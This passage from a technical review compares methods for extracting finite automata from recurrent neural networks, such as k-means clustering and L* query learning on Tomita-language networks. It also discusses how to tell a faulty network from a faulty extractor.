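### Second-order networks on the Tomita languages

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested k-means with a majority vote on second-order networks. For each Tomita language, they trained ten networks on strings of 3 to 15 symbols, giving each network a different random initial hidden state. They then extracted a DFA from each network with every $K$ from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 extractions per language. They counted an extraction as successful if the DFA classified every test string correctly; these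 strings also had 3 to 15 symbols. The success rate ranged from 50% for Tomita 3 to 100% for Tomita 1 and averaged 75%.

Many of the failures came from small values of $K$, the smallest of which could not provide enough regions. When $K$ was below 8, the DFAs for every language except Tomita 1 and 2 were inaccurate and varied widely. The DFAs extracted for Tomita 3, 4 and 7 had one or two states more than the minimal DFA because the networks had received no strings shorter than three symbols.

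Wang and colleagues also describe how a small $K$ can create conflicts even in a stable network, by putting the hidden states for two automaton states in one region. Such a conflict looks the same in the recorded transitions as one caused by drift.

On Tomita 3, extraction recovered the correct DFA for most values of $K$ from networks with more than 20 hidden units, but only for a narrower range from smaller networks. Wang and colleagues take a wide range of working $K$ values as a sign that the hidden states are well separated.

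They present the low sensitivity to initial hidden states as an answer to Kolen, who argued that nearby hidden states can diverge and make extraction fail. But they trained a new network for each initial state, whereas Kolen's argument is about nearby hidden states within one network. Their result shows that training from different initial states usually succeeded, but not whether an unstable network would mislead the extractor.

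### When the DFA beats its network

Wang and colleagues also tested the networks and their DFAs on strings of 200 symbols. The table gives some of the scores, where 1.0 is perfect.

| Language | Passes through the training data | Network, 3–15 symbols | Network, 200 symbols | Extracted DFA, 200 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 3 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.091 | 1.0 |
| Tomita 4 | 40 | 1.0 | 0.0097 | 1.0 |
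| Tomita 4 | 70 | 1.0 | 0.0078 | 1.0 |
| Tomita 5 | 750 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Tomita 5 | 800 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The scores are consistent with F1 rather than plain accuracy. F1 combines the share of accepted strings that belong to the language with the share of the language's strings that are accepted. Half of all strings of length 200 are in Tomita 5, so an automaton that accepts everything would have an F1 score of 0.67, the same as the failed DFA. Very few long strings are in Tomita 4, so a network that wrongly accepts a small share of the others can score near zero. The network's score of 0.0097 on Tomita 4 therefore does not mean that it was wrong on 99% of strings.

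Still, the DFAs for Tomita 3 and 4 were perfect when their networks were not. The parity examples suggest that the partition and the majority vote correct errors that the network does not. A DFA's state records only the current region, so after each symbol the DFA continues as if the hidden state had returned to a typical point of that region, and errors smaller than the region cannot add up. The majority vote then removes the few transitions in which an accumulated error has carried a hidden state over a boundary.

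In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained two networks with only nine hidden units, one on Tomita 3 and one on Tomita 4, until they were perfect on the short test strings. The extracted DFAs were wrong, scoring 93% and 98% on those strings. As the test strings grew from 20 to 200 symbols, the networks made more errors and the DFAs made fewer. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the growing share of strings outside the language, most of which the wrong DFAs also rejected. For Tomita 4, the share of strings inside the language falls from 21% at length 20 to about 6 in 100 million at length 200. An automaton that rejects everything would improve in the same way, so these results are weak evidence that the DFAs had captured the languages.

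In both experiments, the DFA is more accurate than the network on long strings because it leaves out errors that the network makes, so it is less faithful to the network. The two small networks made no errors on the short test strings, so every error their DFAs made there, on 7% and 2% of the strings, was a disagreement with the network.

### A grid on gated networks

Weiss and colleagues tried the grid method on GRU networks they had trained on random regular languages with ten-state minimal DFAs. They used two intervals per unit and a breadth-first search, which did not produce a complete DFA within the limit of 1,000 seconds. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states, and their coverage of strings of length 1,000 (the share they could process to the end) was close to zero.

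The partial automata were often more than 99% accurate on the strings they covered. Weiss and colleagues suggest this may be because the grid is fine enough to describe the network, or because it has so many regions that nearly every hidden state gets its own. In the second case, the automaton mostly repeats what the search already found.

A separate 50-second run supports the second explanation for the largest networks. GRUs with 500 hidden units, trained on ten-state languages over three letters, gave about 1,200 states. These covered every string of length 5 and none of the sampled strings of length 10. There are 1,093 strings of up to six letters over such an alphabet, so the search had probably given almost every string its own state. The number of states also depended on computing time. Networks with 50 units gave more states, about 4,600, because they ran faster and the search got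 further.

Small, nearly faithful automata existed for these networks, but the grid method could not find them. Using query learning, Weiss and colleagues extracted DFAs from the same networks within 30 seconds, most with 10 or 11 states. These DFAs agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of sampled strings at every length tested, up to 1,000.

### Splitting regions instead of voting

Some extractors change the partition when they find a conflict. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) does this for transducers, which are automata that produce output as they read. It uses k-means to form the first regions, and a splitting algorithm then tries to repair any region with several successors or outputs for one symbol. The method in *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) links hidden states that lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other and treats each linked group as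 a state. It then merges groups until the machine is deterministic. If it meets an inconsistency, it halves $\varepsilon$ and starts again.

This second method could expose the drift in the capped parity network, but only with the right sample. If the sample includes a 1 followed by 200 zeros, the hidden states form a chain from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Any $\varepsilon$ above 0.01 links the whole chain into one group that contains both accepting and rejecting states, so the method would have to reduce $\varepsilon$ until every value was separate. If the sample contains only strings of up to 60 symbols, the gap between −0.41 and 0.42 keeps the accepting and rejecting states apart, and the method would return the parity DFA without finding any inconsistency. That DFA reproduces the sampled runs but may not match the network on longer ones.

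Jacobsson, Frank and Federici describe an earlier extractor of this kind, CrySSMEx, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*. It starts with one region and records each conflict as a set of probabilities. It then splits the regions that cause conflicts, merges states that appear equivalent, and repeats until every probability is 0 or 1. A researcher who stops it early gets a small probabilistic machine to inspect.

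Their example also shows that the less frequent successor is not always an error. They ran CrySSMEx on a network that predicted the next word in 200 sentences without any grammatical mistakes. In the first machine with several states, the word "woman" led from one state to another with probability 0.04, and the second state predicted the end of the sentence. That prediction is correct after the last noun of these sentences but not after earlier nouns, and the region included both positions. A majority vote would have deleted this correct prediction, whereas in the capped parity network it deletes a mistake, and the counts alone are not enough to tell the two cases apart.

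### Six states and 190 states

In *Sentence-processing in echo state networks*, Frank and Jacobsson (2010) used CrySSMEx to compare a network that generalised well with one that did not. An echo state network has fixed random recurrent weights, and training normally changes only its output weights. Both networks had the same 100 recurrent units and learned to predict the next word in an artificial language of 26 words. The standard network had random input weights. The other network's input weights reflected how often words occurred next to each other in the training data, so words of the same grammatical category had similar weights.

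The training sentences never used male nouns as subjects or female nouns as objects. The test sentences reversed these roles, as in "boys like girls that men see". Frank and Jacobsson ran both networks on 2,700 such sentences and 2,700 with the familiar roles, and extracted a machine from each network's hidden states and predictions.

| | Adjusted input weights | Random input weights |
|---|---|---|
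| Rounds until the machine was deterministic | 3 | 12 |
| States in the final machine | 6 | 190 |

The six-state machine treated all nouns alike and made no grammatical errors. For the standard network, the first round gave three states and the second gave seven, with many conflicts. Even these small machines showed that the network often predicted a noun directly after another noun, which the grammar never allows, although its average prediction error after nouns was only slightly higher than the other network's.

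Frank and Jacobsson attribute the difference to how the hidden states are arranged. With adjusted weights, words of one category lead to nearby hidden states, so a few regions are enough, but with random weights, hidden states with the same function can be far apart. CrySSMEx also reproduces the network's mistakes, and describing an erratic set of mistakes takes many states. The 190-state machine may therefore be a faithful description of this network on these sentences.

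The comparison covers only one pair of networks, and it tests words in new positions, not longer strings. Every sentence had the same structure and was seven words long, counting the end marker. The result shows that poor generalisation can produce a very large machine, but the comparison does not measure drift or divergence over time.

### Clusters before training

Even well-separated regions with no conflicts do not prove that training has created automaton states. In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, Kolen (1994) tested an untrained network with two hidden units and random weights. He gave it all strings of up to eight symbols from the Reber grammar, a small finite-state grammar from psychology experiments. The hidden states clustered by the last two symbols. In this grammar the last two symbols determine the automaton state, so the clusters matched the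 automaton before any learning. Other researchers had credited such clusters to training.

In *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková attribute such clusters to contraction. Networks with sigmoid units commonly start with small weights, and each input symbol then shrinks the distances between hidden states. Strings that share their final symbols therefore lead to nearby states. If each symbol at least halves the distances in a network with 16 units, any two strings with the same last five symbols lead to hidden states within 0.125 of each other, regardless of the earlier symbols.

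Such clusters can be useful for prediction. Tiňo and colleagues applied k-means to the hidden states of networks with 16 recurrent units, before and after training, and used the frequency of each next symbol in a cluster as a forecast. They let the network update the hidden state, so they did not extract a full automaton. One task used a sequence of changes in a chaotic laser's activity, and the other used a language with nested structure. In the table, 0 is a perfect score and 1 is the score for guessing evenly among the four symbols.

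| Predictor | Laser | Nested language |
|---|---|---|
| Markov model with variable memory | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Clusters from untrained networks | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Trained networks | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Clusters from trained networks | 0.14 | 0.51 |

On the laser data, most of the predictive power was present before training. Training made a larger difference on the nested language, where the best possible score is about 0.48, because recent symbols are often not enough for prediction. Tiňo and colleagues therefore recommend extraction from the untrained network as a baseline for judging how much a trained network has learned.

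An untrained network is an important baseline for DFA extraction because its clusters can pass every check within the procedure. If the network has four regions, one for each pair of final symbols over 0 and 1, the current region and the next symbol always determine the next region. The extractor therefore finds no conflicts and returns a DFA with at most four states. For the Reber grammar, states based on the final symbols could even be the right ones. They could not be right for any of the seven Tomita languages, because no fixed number of final symbols decides membership. The correct DFAs that Wang and colleagues extracted must therefore reflect something the networks learned, even where the networks failed on long strings.

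## What query learning returns from an unstable network

L* uses only the network's labels for strings, so the arrangement of the hidden states does not matter. It gives two prefixes separate states only after finding a continuation that makes the network label them differently. Weiss and colleagues conclude that every state in the extracted automaton is based on concrete input to the network. Zuurmond (2024), in *Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks*, proves that the extracted automaton therefore never has more states than the minimal DFA for the network's own language, though it can have far more than the minimal DFA for the target language.

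Query learning avoids one failure of clustering. The parity network that multiplies $h$ by 1.05 at every step labels every string correctly, but k-means with three centres extracted a one-state automaton from it because its hidden states spread out. L* returns the two-state parity DFA, which agrees with the network on every string. Networks that make rare errors are a harder case, because each error is part of the language that L* learns.

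### From two states to 201

The capped parity network flips the sign of $h$ for each 1 and adds 0.01 to $h$ for each 0, up to a limit of 1. As it does on exact parity, L* first proposes the two-state DFA, with the empty prefix and 1 as the stored prefixes for its two states.

Suppose the equivalence test then returns a 1 followed by 101 zeros, which the network accepts and the DFA rejects. Zuurmond describes how L* can turn such a counterexample into a new state. L* replaces longer and longer beginnings of the string, each with the stored prefix for the DFA state it leads to, until the network's label for the resulting string changes. In the two-state DFA, 10 leads to the same state as 1. Replacing 10 with 1 leaves a 1 followed by 100 zeros, which the network rejects. A continuation of 100 zeros therefore separates 10 from 1, so L* adds 10 as a third state and the 100 zeros as a new column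 in its table.

The three-state automaton still rejects the counterexample, because reading a 0 in the new state leads back to that state. L* can therefore use the counterexample again. This time a suffix of 99 zeros distinguishes the string 100 from the string 10, which adds a fourth state. Each further pass adds a state for one more zero. After 100 passes the automaton has 102 states, one for each of the 101 values of $h$ from −1 to 0 and one for all the values above 0.

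This automaton agrees with the network on every string of up to 103 symbols, but it treats all positive values of $h$ as equal. The two disagree on the string made of a 1, 50 zeros, two more 1s and 51 zeros. The network reads 101 zeros in the odd state and wrongly accepts. The automaton drops its count of the first 50 zeros when it returns to the even state, so it rejects. L* needs more counterexamples of this kind to separate the positive values. With a perfect equivalence test, it would stop at 201 states, the size of the network's minimal DFA. It would never stop on the uncapped network, whose language is not regular.

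Weiss and colleagues saw a similar effect in trained networks, where long counterexamples often produced very large automata that did not generalise well. Their method therefore always returns the shortest counterexample. This does not help in the parity example, where the shortest counterexample has 102 symbols and adds 100 states that all describe a single run of zeros.

### When the equivalence test misses the fault

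If the equivalence test uses only strings of up to 101 symbols, L* stops at two states and returns the same automaton as clustering did. That automaton is correct for parity but not for the network.

A statistical guarantee does not prevent this. In PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, the equivalence test compares the automaton with the network on random strings. For the $t$-th proposed automaton, it uses

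$$m_t = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + t\ln 2\right)$$

strings. If the two agree on all of them, then with confidence $1-\delta$ they disagree on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of strings drawn in the same way. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, used $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\delta = 0.01$ and strings of 4 to 20 symbols in one comparison. This means about 5,300 tests for the first automaton. On the capped parity network, none of them could reveal an error. The guarantee would be true, but only for strings of 4 to 20 symbols. With random strings of 1,000 symbols, of which roughly one or two in a thousand are errors, the same number of tests should find between five and ten.

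Weiss and colleagues' test has no fixed length limit, but it would also accept the two-state DFA. It relies on the same kind of breadth-first search as some clustering extractors, so once the boundary at 0 separates $h = 1$ from $h = -1$, the search ends before any drift can build up. Weiss and colleagues note that the test can end in agreement even when the automaton and the network are not equivalent.

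### Small automata from well-trained networks

In 2018 experiments by Weiss and colleagues, query learning worked well on most networks that had learned their target. They trained one GRU on each Tomita language and recovered the correct DFA from each in under two seconds. They also trained 54 GRUs and LSTMs on random regular languages whose minimal DFAs had five or ten states. Of the 54 extractions, 36 ended with the target language within 30 seconds.

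Some of the other extractions had produced larger automata when they ran out of time. For example, three GRUs with 50 units, trained on five-state languages over five letters, gave DFAs with 150, 93 and 5 states. On average, these agreed with their networks on more than 99.8% of sampled strings at every length tested. The extra states may therefore describe errors that rarely appeared in the samples.

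Extraction can also stop too early. For one LSTM trained on a five-state language, it returned a two-state DFA, which reduced the average agreement for that LSTM's group of three networks to about 93%. Weiss and colleagues suggest starting with a finer partition when sampling shows that the automaton is too simple.

### The email network

The email LSTM made no errors on its training and test strings, but in less than two seconds the extractor found 25.net, which the network wrongly accepts. It soon found 5x.nem and 2hs.net as well. L* kept adding states and proposed a 134-state DFA after 178 seconds. The extractor found a counterexample to this DFA about four seconds later, but L* could not finish processing it within the 400-second limit. The 134-state DFA was hardly better than guessing on the training strings.

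This result is consistent with the guarantee that every state rests on concrete input, because the guarantee does not cover the transitions between states. L* chooses the target of each transition by matching behaviour on the continuations tried so far. With 38 symbols, a 134-state DFA has 5,092 transitions, and if the DFA still lacks many of the network's states, many of these transitions must lead to the wrong place. A single wrong transition can make the DFA mislabel a string. This probably explains the poor result, although Weiss and colleagues do not analyse it. They suspect that no small DFA can describe what the network learned.

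The email network's errors are not failures of length generalization, since 25.net has six characters and the training strings had up to 34. There are about three billion six-character strings over this alphabet, so a network can fit 40,000 training examples and still misclassify many other strings. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one the researchers had supplied.

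Two other networks with perfect training and test accuracy also gave large automata when the time limit ended the extraction, but these automata described their networks well:

| Network | Target language | States in the last DFA | Agreement with the network on training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | simple email addresses | 134 | near chance |
| LSTM | digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters between them | 118 | 100% |
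| GRU | simple lists in the JSON data format | 441 | 100% |

The number of states is therefore weak evidence of how well the automaton describes the network. The result for the digit network also depended heavily on the time limit. L* proposed the correct target DFA after 9.5 seconds, and the equivalence test needed another 85 seconds to find that the network accepts aca11, which contains only one of the five digits. With a one-minute limit, the researchers would have obtained the target DFA and no example of an error.

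### Stronger tests on the same networks

Muškardin used L* with three equivalence tests on networks trained on the Tomita languages, with a limit of 500 seconds per extraction. All the networks had 100% training and test accuracy. The first equivalence test was the one by Weiss and colleagues, and the second was random sampling with a PAC guarantee. The third uses the proposed automaton to choose strings that return to states L* has already found and then explore new paths from there. The table gives the number of states in each final automaton.

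| Language | Minimal DFA of the target | Test by Weiss and colleagues | Random sampling | Guided by the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| Tomita 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| Tomita 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| Tomita 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tomita 5 | 4 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| Tomita 6 | 3 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| Tomita 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

For Tomita 3, L* stopped at the target DFA with two of the three tests, although the network's language needs at least 3,945 states. For Tomita 7, L* stopped before reaching the target when it used the test by Weiss and colleagues. Only the Tomita 4 network gave the same result with every test. It may be correct on strings of every length, or it may have a fault that all three tests missed.

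A separate run on Tomita 3 shows why the guided test finds so many more errors. Once L* had proposed the five-state target DFA, random sampling needed 33,929 strings to find a counterexample and the guided test needed 1,428. After that, the guided test never needed more than 124 strings for a counterexample, and its automaton had 431 states by the tenth round. Random sampling still needed more than 20,000 strings each time and stopped at 46 states. Muškardin attributes this to the new states that the first error adds to the automaton, which a guided test can start from to look for related errors.

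Muškardin treats the largest automaton as the most accurate description of the network. The automaton's size is a lower bound on the number of states needed to recognize the network's language. But an unfinished automaton with many states can still agree poorly with its network, as the email example shows, so the comparison should also measure how often each automaton agrees with the network on a common set of strings.

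Guided tests can also miss drift if they don't follow the right paths. One of Muškardin's tests has a setting $p$, the probability that the next symbol leaves the automaton in its current state. He gives 0.2 as an example and used the test on bracket languages, where most errors involve changes of state. On the two-state parity DFA, $p = 0.2$ would almost never produce 101 zeros in a row. With $p = 0.99$, a string of 1,000 symbols would contain about five stays in the odd state, each with about a 36% chance of including at least 101 zeros, so a single test would probably expose the fault.

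Knowledge of the target can also guide the search. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) compares each automaton that L* proposes with a specification of correct behaviour, and checks any difference on the network. The method found misclassified strings faster than random sampling did, and often found whole families of them, in the form of loops in the automaton. But on the capped parity network, the first proposed automaton already satisfies the specification, so finding the network's errors again depends on whether the equivalence test includes long enough strings.

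When the equivalence test is weak, L* often returns a DFA for the target language instead of the network's language. Zuurmond trained an LSTM on a language similar to that of the digit network, and it classified 99.57% of test strings correctly. He then ran L* on it 200 times with random sampling and an error tolerance of 1%. The DFA matched the target language exactly in 119 runs and included some of the network's mistakes in only 5.

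If the network's language is not regular, a strong test keeps finding counterexamples indefinitely, so the researcher must set a limit. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) sometimes replaced L* with the Kearns–Vazirani algorithm, which needs about as many rounds as the DFA has states, so limiting the rounds also limits the DFA's size. For one network in an extraction competition, they found an 18-state DFA with an error rate of 0.0002% on the organisers' hidden test strings, but a stronger test still found many counterexamples, according to Muškardin's thesis.

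### Networks stopped at 85% accuracy

*Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (Dave, Giles and colleagues, 2024) is the largest direct comparison of the two approaches. The researchers report training 3,600 networks, though parts of the paper give 3,200. The networks were LSTMs, GRUs, second-order networks and MIRNNs, which approximate second-order networks with fewer weights. Each type was trained with ten random seeds on the Tomita languages and on Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets and are not regular. Training strings had 2 to 50 symbols, and test strings had up to 100.

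In one condition, the researchers stopped training on the Tomita languages once validation accuracy passed 85%, and no network in this group went above 90%. They argue that a useful extractor should also work on such networks, because networks rarely reach perfect accuracy outside artificial tasks.

Clustering produced five DFAs from each network, with increasing numbers of clusters, and the one that did best on the validation set was kept. The L* DFAs came from the method of Weiss and colleagues. On fully trained Tomita networks, clustering and L* gave DFAs of similar accuracy but very different sizes. For Tomita 5, whose minimal DFA has four states, the largest L* automaton had more than 200 states for three of the four network types and about 150 for the other. Clustering gave fewer than 10 states for most seeds. The paper's abstract instead links L* automata of more than 100 states to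 the partly trained networks, so it is unclear how much of the growth is due to stopping training early.

On the partly trained networks, L* failed to produce valid DFAs for LSTMs and GRUs on Tomita 3 and 7, and its accuracy varied widely on Tomita 5 and 6. Dave and colleagues conclude that clustering is more stable, meaning that its test accuracy has a lower standard deviation across the ten seeds.

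### Whether clustering is more stable

Their test strings are labelled by the target language, so the scores measure accuracy on that language, not fidelity to the network. If a network is right on 85% of the test strings, a DFA that copies it perfectly also scores 85%. A DFA that matches the target perfectly scores 100% but disagrees with the network on 15% of the strings. Choosing the best of five clustering DFAs on the validation set also raises the clustering score, because it picks the DFA closest to the target.

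The measure of stability has the same problem. A program that ignored the network and always printed the four-state DFA for Tomita 5 would have perfect accuracy and a standard deviation of zero. Ten networks trained from different seeds can make different errors, and a faithful extractor should then return ten different automata. The standard deviation across seeds therefore reflects both differences between the networks and any instability in the extractor.

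The sizes may also reflect the complexity of the network's own language. If L* worked as designed and returned an automaton with 200 states, the network's language needs at least 200 states. A DFA with fewer than 10 states therefore can't match the network on every string, though it may match on nearly all the strings that a researcher samples.

Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud report fidelity and accuracy separately in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*. They trained an LSTM on Tomita 5 that was right on 83% of all strings of up to 15 symbols. L* returned a four-state DFA that agreed with the network on 100% of these strings, to two decimal places, so it was also right on 83%. The measure that Dave and colleagues use would rate this result as mediocre. Four is also the correct number of states for Tomita 5, so the DFA's size does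 not show that its language is wrong. A network that accepted every string of even length would get the reported scores, including a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67.

The method used by Wickramasinghe and colleagues tests strings in order of length, only up to the training length, and can stop when it has searched more than five symbols past the last counterexample. They argue that later discrepancies are then unlikely. The capped parity network is an exception, since its first error is at length 102.

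A time limit can make extraction return an inaccurate automaton even when the network is accurate. One test language contains the strings whose fifth symbol from the end is 1, and its minimal DFA has 32 states. An LSTM was 99% accurate on this language, but after ten seconds L* had built a DFA with only 28 states, which agreed with the network on 68% of strings.

Some of the evidence from Dave and colleagues counts against L* even as a way to describe the network. The share of strings on which a network and a DFA disagree is at least the difference between their accuracies on those strings. On the Dyck languages, LSTMs and GRUs came close to 100% accuracy, but many of the DFAs L* extracted from them scored below 50%, so these DFAs must have disagreed with their networks on about half of the test strings or more. Dave and colleagues also found that the L* results depended heavily on the initial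 counterexamples, which is a weakness of the extractor, not the network. Muškardin similarly found that the automaton extracted from a single Tomita 5 network had from 5 to 4,953 states, depending on the equivalence test.

On this evidence, clustering is the better choice for recovering a simple target language from an imperfect network. The study does not show that clustering describes such networks more faithfully. Showing that would require measuring how well each DFA agrees with its own network, and repeating the extraction on the same network to see how much the result changes.

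## Telling a faulty network from a faulty extractor

An extraction can succeed or fail, and the network can be stable or unstable, so there are four cases. In the table, a network is stable if it meets Casey's condition on regions for the target language's minimal DFA, and an extraction succeeds if it returns that DFA.

| | Stable network | Unstable network |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction succeeds | Parity network with the tanh rule: k-means with two centres returns the two-state DFA | Capped parity network: k-means on strings of up to 60 symbols returns the two-state DFA, but the network makes errors from length 102 |
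| Extraction fails | Parity network with multiplier 1.05: k-means with three centres returns a one-state automaton, but the network labels every string correctly | Uncapped parity network: L* with a strong equivalence test adds states without end |

The network with multiplier 1.05 counts as stable even though its hidden state keeps growing, because its two regions are the half-lines above 1 and below −1.

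Extraction can therefore succeed on a network that generalizes poorly to long strings and fail on one that generalizes well. The capped network mislabels long strings but still yields the right DFA, while the 1.05 network is right at every length and yields a useless one. Whether extraction fails also depends on the extractor and its settings. L* recovers the parity DFA from the 1.05 network, and with a strong enough equivalence test it returns a 201-state machine for the capped network. That machine counts as a failure here, although it describes the network perfectly.

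To check the extractor alone, one can run it on a network built to follow the target DFA, for instance by Omlin and Giles's construction. If extraction fails there, the extractor or its settings must be at fault. Testing the network takes more work, and no single test covers drift, merging and divergence.

### Strings far beyond the training length

The most direct test is to run the network on much longer strings than it saw in training and compare its labels with those of the target language. One wrong label proves that the network does not compute that language. A perfect score is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on which strings were tested. Random strings seldom expose the capped parity network, but the single string of a 1 followed by 101 zeros does. The test set should therefore include long runs of one symbol and many repetitions of short blocks that return the automaton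 to the same state.

*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) describes a recent test of this type. A model tracks which of five states each of five entities has while a sequence of operations swaps them in pairs. The training examples contain 2 to 10 swaps, and the tests use separate bands of 11–19, 20–40 and 40–80. The bands help distinguish a sudden collapse just past the training length from a slow decline. But the longest test is only eight times the longest training example, so a parity network trained on up to 10 symbols could follow the capped rule and still pass every band. Each operation also changes the assignment, so the test has no symbol that should leave the state unchanged, which is the kind that caused the drift in the parity network.

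Tino and colleagues designed a test for those symbols and called it a state degradation diagram. For each automaton state that a symbol leaves unchanged, they take the shortest prefix that leads to the state, append more and more copies of the symbol, and try short continuations that tell the automaton states apart. If the network's outputs match those for a different state, they draw an arrow from the old state to the new one. For the capped parity network, the diagram would have an arrow from odd to even, starting at 101 zeros.

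They used it on a network with two recurrent units, trained on a machine with states A, B, C and D. The symbol b moves the machine one state along until it reaches D, and a leaves every state unchanged. The training strings had at most five a's in a row, and the network reproduced all of them. It was still right on b followed by eight a's and on bb followed by ten. With more a's, its hidden state moved from B's region towards D's, or from C's towards A's. Under repeated a's, the network had only two attracting points, one for A and one for D. The hidden states for B and C started close to the border between the two basins of attraction, where movement is slow at first, so they appeared stationary on short strings.

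In a second example, the diagram shows which states fail and how soon, which an accuracy score does not. The machine had seven states, and the symbol a leaves each one unchanged. The network, which had six recurrent units, held three of the states under repeated a's. Two others turned into different states after five and eight repetitions, and the last two lasted 27 and 40 repetitions before the hidden state moved to a point that matched no state of the machine. A diagram without arrows covers only the numbers of repetitions the researcher tried.

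### Disturbing a hidden state

A researcher can test whether a network corrects errors by adding a small disturbance to its hidden state and following the disturbed and undisturbed runs on the same input, as Chung and colleagues did. The researcher has to compare the disturbance with the distance between states, because both may shrink or grow at the same rate. In the parity network with multiplier 1.05, for example, an initial disturbance of 0.1 keeps growing but stays at 5% of the distance between the two states.

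The test also has to cover every automaton state. In the capped parity network, suppose a disturbance moves $h$ from 1 to 0.9 in the even state. Ten zeros bring it back to 1. But if a disturbance moves $h$ from −1 to −0.9 in the odd state, ten zeros move it further from −1, to −0.8. A researcher who disturbed only the even state would wrongly conclude that the network corrects its errors.

Larger disturbances show how far a stable state can be pushed before the network settles in a different one. With the tanh rule for 0, the odd state is at −0.945 and the border between the two basins is near −0.01. Repeated zeros therefore correct a push toward the border of up to about 0.93, and a bigger push makes the network settle in the even state.

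A network that passes the disturbance test is robust, but it may still compute the wrong language, so the labels should be tested too.

### Spread against separation

If the target automaton is known, the ratio $q(t)$ of spread to separation, from the section on drift, can reveal a fault before any label is wrong. For the capped parity network on random strings, $q$ is roughly 0.01 after 25 symbols, 0.03 after 100 and 0.1 after 1,000, if the error is treated as a random walk. All three values are far below the threshold of 0.5, but the ratio more than doubles between symbols 25 and 100, before the network can mislabel a string. In a stable network the ratio levels off, so its trend is more informative than whether it has crossed the threshold.

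The ratio can fail to show that states are merging. In the network with multiplier 0.95, all even strings of a given length lead to one value of $h$, and all odd strings of that length lead to another. The spread is therefore zero, and so is $q(t)$, even though the distance between the two states falls from 2 to 0.02 over 90 symbols. The separation therefore also needs its own plot, alongside the precision of the arithmetic and the position of the readout's threshold.

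For the 1.05 network, $q(t)$ is also zero at every step, and here the separation grows. The fault is therefore in the extractor. The two states are perfectly separate at each step, and k-means mixed them up only because it pooled hidden states from all 60 steps.

### Many prefixes, one continuation

Kolen bases his criticism of extraction on automata theory's definition of a state, in which two states are the same if and only if they produce the same outputs for all possible future inputs. This suggests testing the network without regions, by collecting many prefixes that lead to one state of the target DFA, appending the same continuation to each, and comparing the network's labels.

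In the capped parity network, the prefixes 1 and 1 followed by 50 zeros both belong to the odd state. After 51 more zeros, the network rejects the shorter string, at $h = -0.49$, and accepts the longer one, at $h = 0.01$. In the 1.05 network, the same two prefixes leave $h$ at −1.05 and about −12, yet the network gives them the same label after every continuation.

The possible results have different meanings:

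- If prefixes of one state get different labels, the network does not follow the target DFA, and no other choice of regions would change this.
- If prefixes of different states get the same label after every continuation that should separate them, the network has merged the states.
- If all labels are as the target requires but the extractor has assigned the prefixes to the wrong states, the extractor is at fault, at least for the strings tried.

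*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) builds a test for transformers on the same idea, the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Its compression score measures whether a model treats two sequences alike when they reach the same state, and its distinction scores measure how well the model separates sequences that reach different states. A model trained on championship Othello games had a compression precision of 0.00, compared with 1.00 for the true rules, and a distinction precision of 0.65. It had learned to tell many positions apart, but not that different move orders can lead to the same position. A test with only one prefix per state would have missed this failure.

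### Extracting again at a finer resolution

The remaining test is to repeat the extraction with smaller regions and longer strings and see whether the extracted machine stops growing. Blair and Pollack developed this into a test of whether a network's language is regular, using their procedure from the section on merging and divergence, which splits regions until each has one successor per symbol.

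For example, on a network trained on Tomita 4, the language of strings that don't contain 000, the procedure starts with an accepting region and a rejecting region. It splits the accepting region into the points that a 0 sends to rejection, which represent strings ending in 00, and the rest. It then splits the rest by whether a 0 leads into the 00 region. The resulting four regions have no conflicts and are the four states of the minimal DFA.

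Stopping extraction early also yields reliable information. The unfinished machine contains every path the network can take and some it cannot. If all of the machine's paths for a string end in rejection, the network must reject the string. From the second and third machines for the network trained on Tomita 2, Blair and Pollack could infer that the network rejects every string ending in 1 or in 110 and accepts any string made of one or more repetitions of 10.

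The procedure rounds each new hidden state to the nearest point of a finite grid, so it always stops, even for a non-regular language. Blair and Pollack therefore compared the largest machine from a 200 by 200 grid with the largest from a 500 by 500 grid. They checked the networks after every 200 passes through the training data. In each row of the table, the network had already learned all its training strings.

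| Target language | Passes | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid | Minimal DFA of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1 | 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tomita 2 | 600 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| Tomita 3 | 400 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| Tomita 4 | 200 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| Tomita 4 | 400 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tomita 5 | 800 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| Tomita 6 | 200 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| Tomita 6 | 600 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
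| Tomita 7 | 600 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

Blair and Pollack take the language to be regular if the extracted machine is the same size on both grids, and non-regular if its size rises steeply on the finer grid. The steepest rise is for Tomita 6 after 200 passes, where the machine grew almost in proportion to the grid, with 5.5 times as many states for 6.25 times as many points. After 600 passes, the same network gave the correct three-state DFA. The networks for Tomita 2, 3 and 7 were still non-regular after 10,000 passes.

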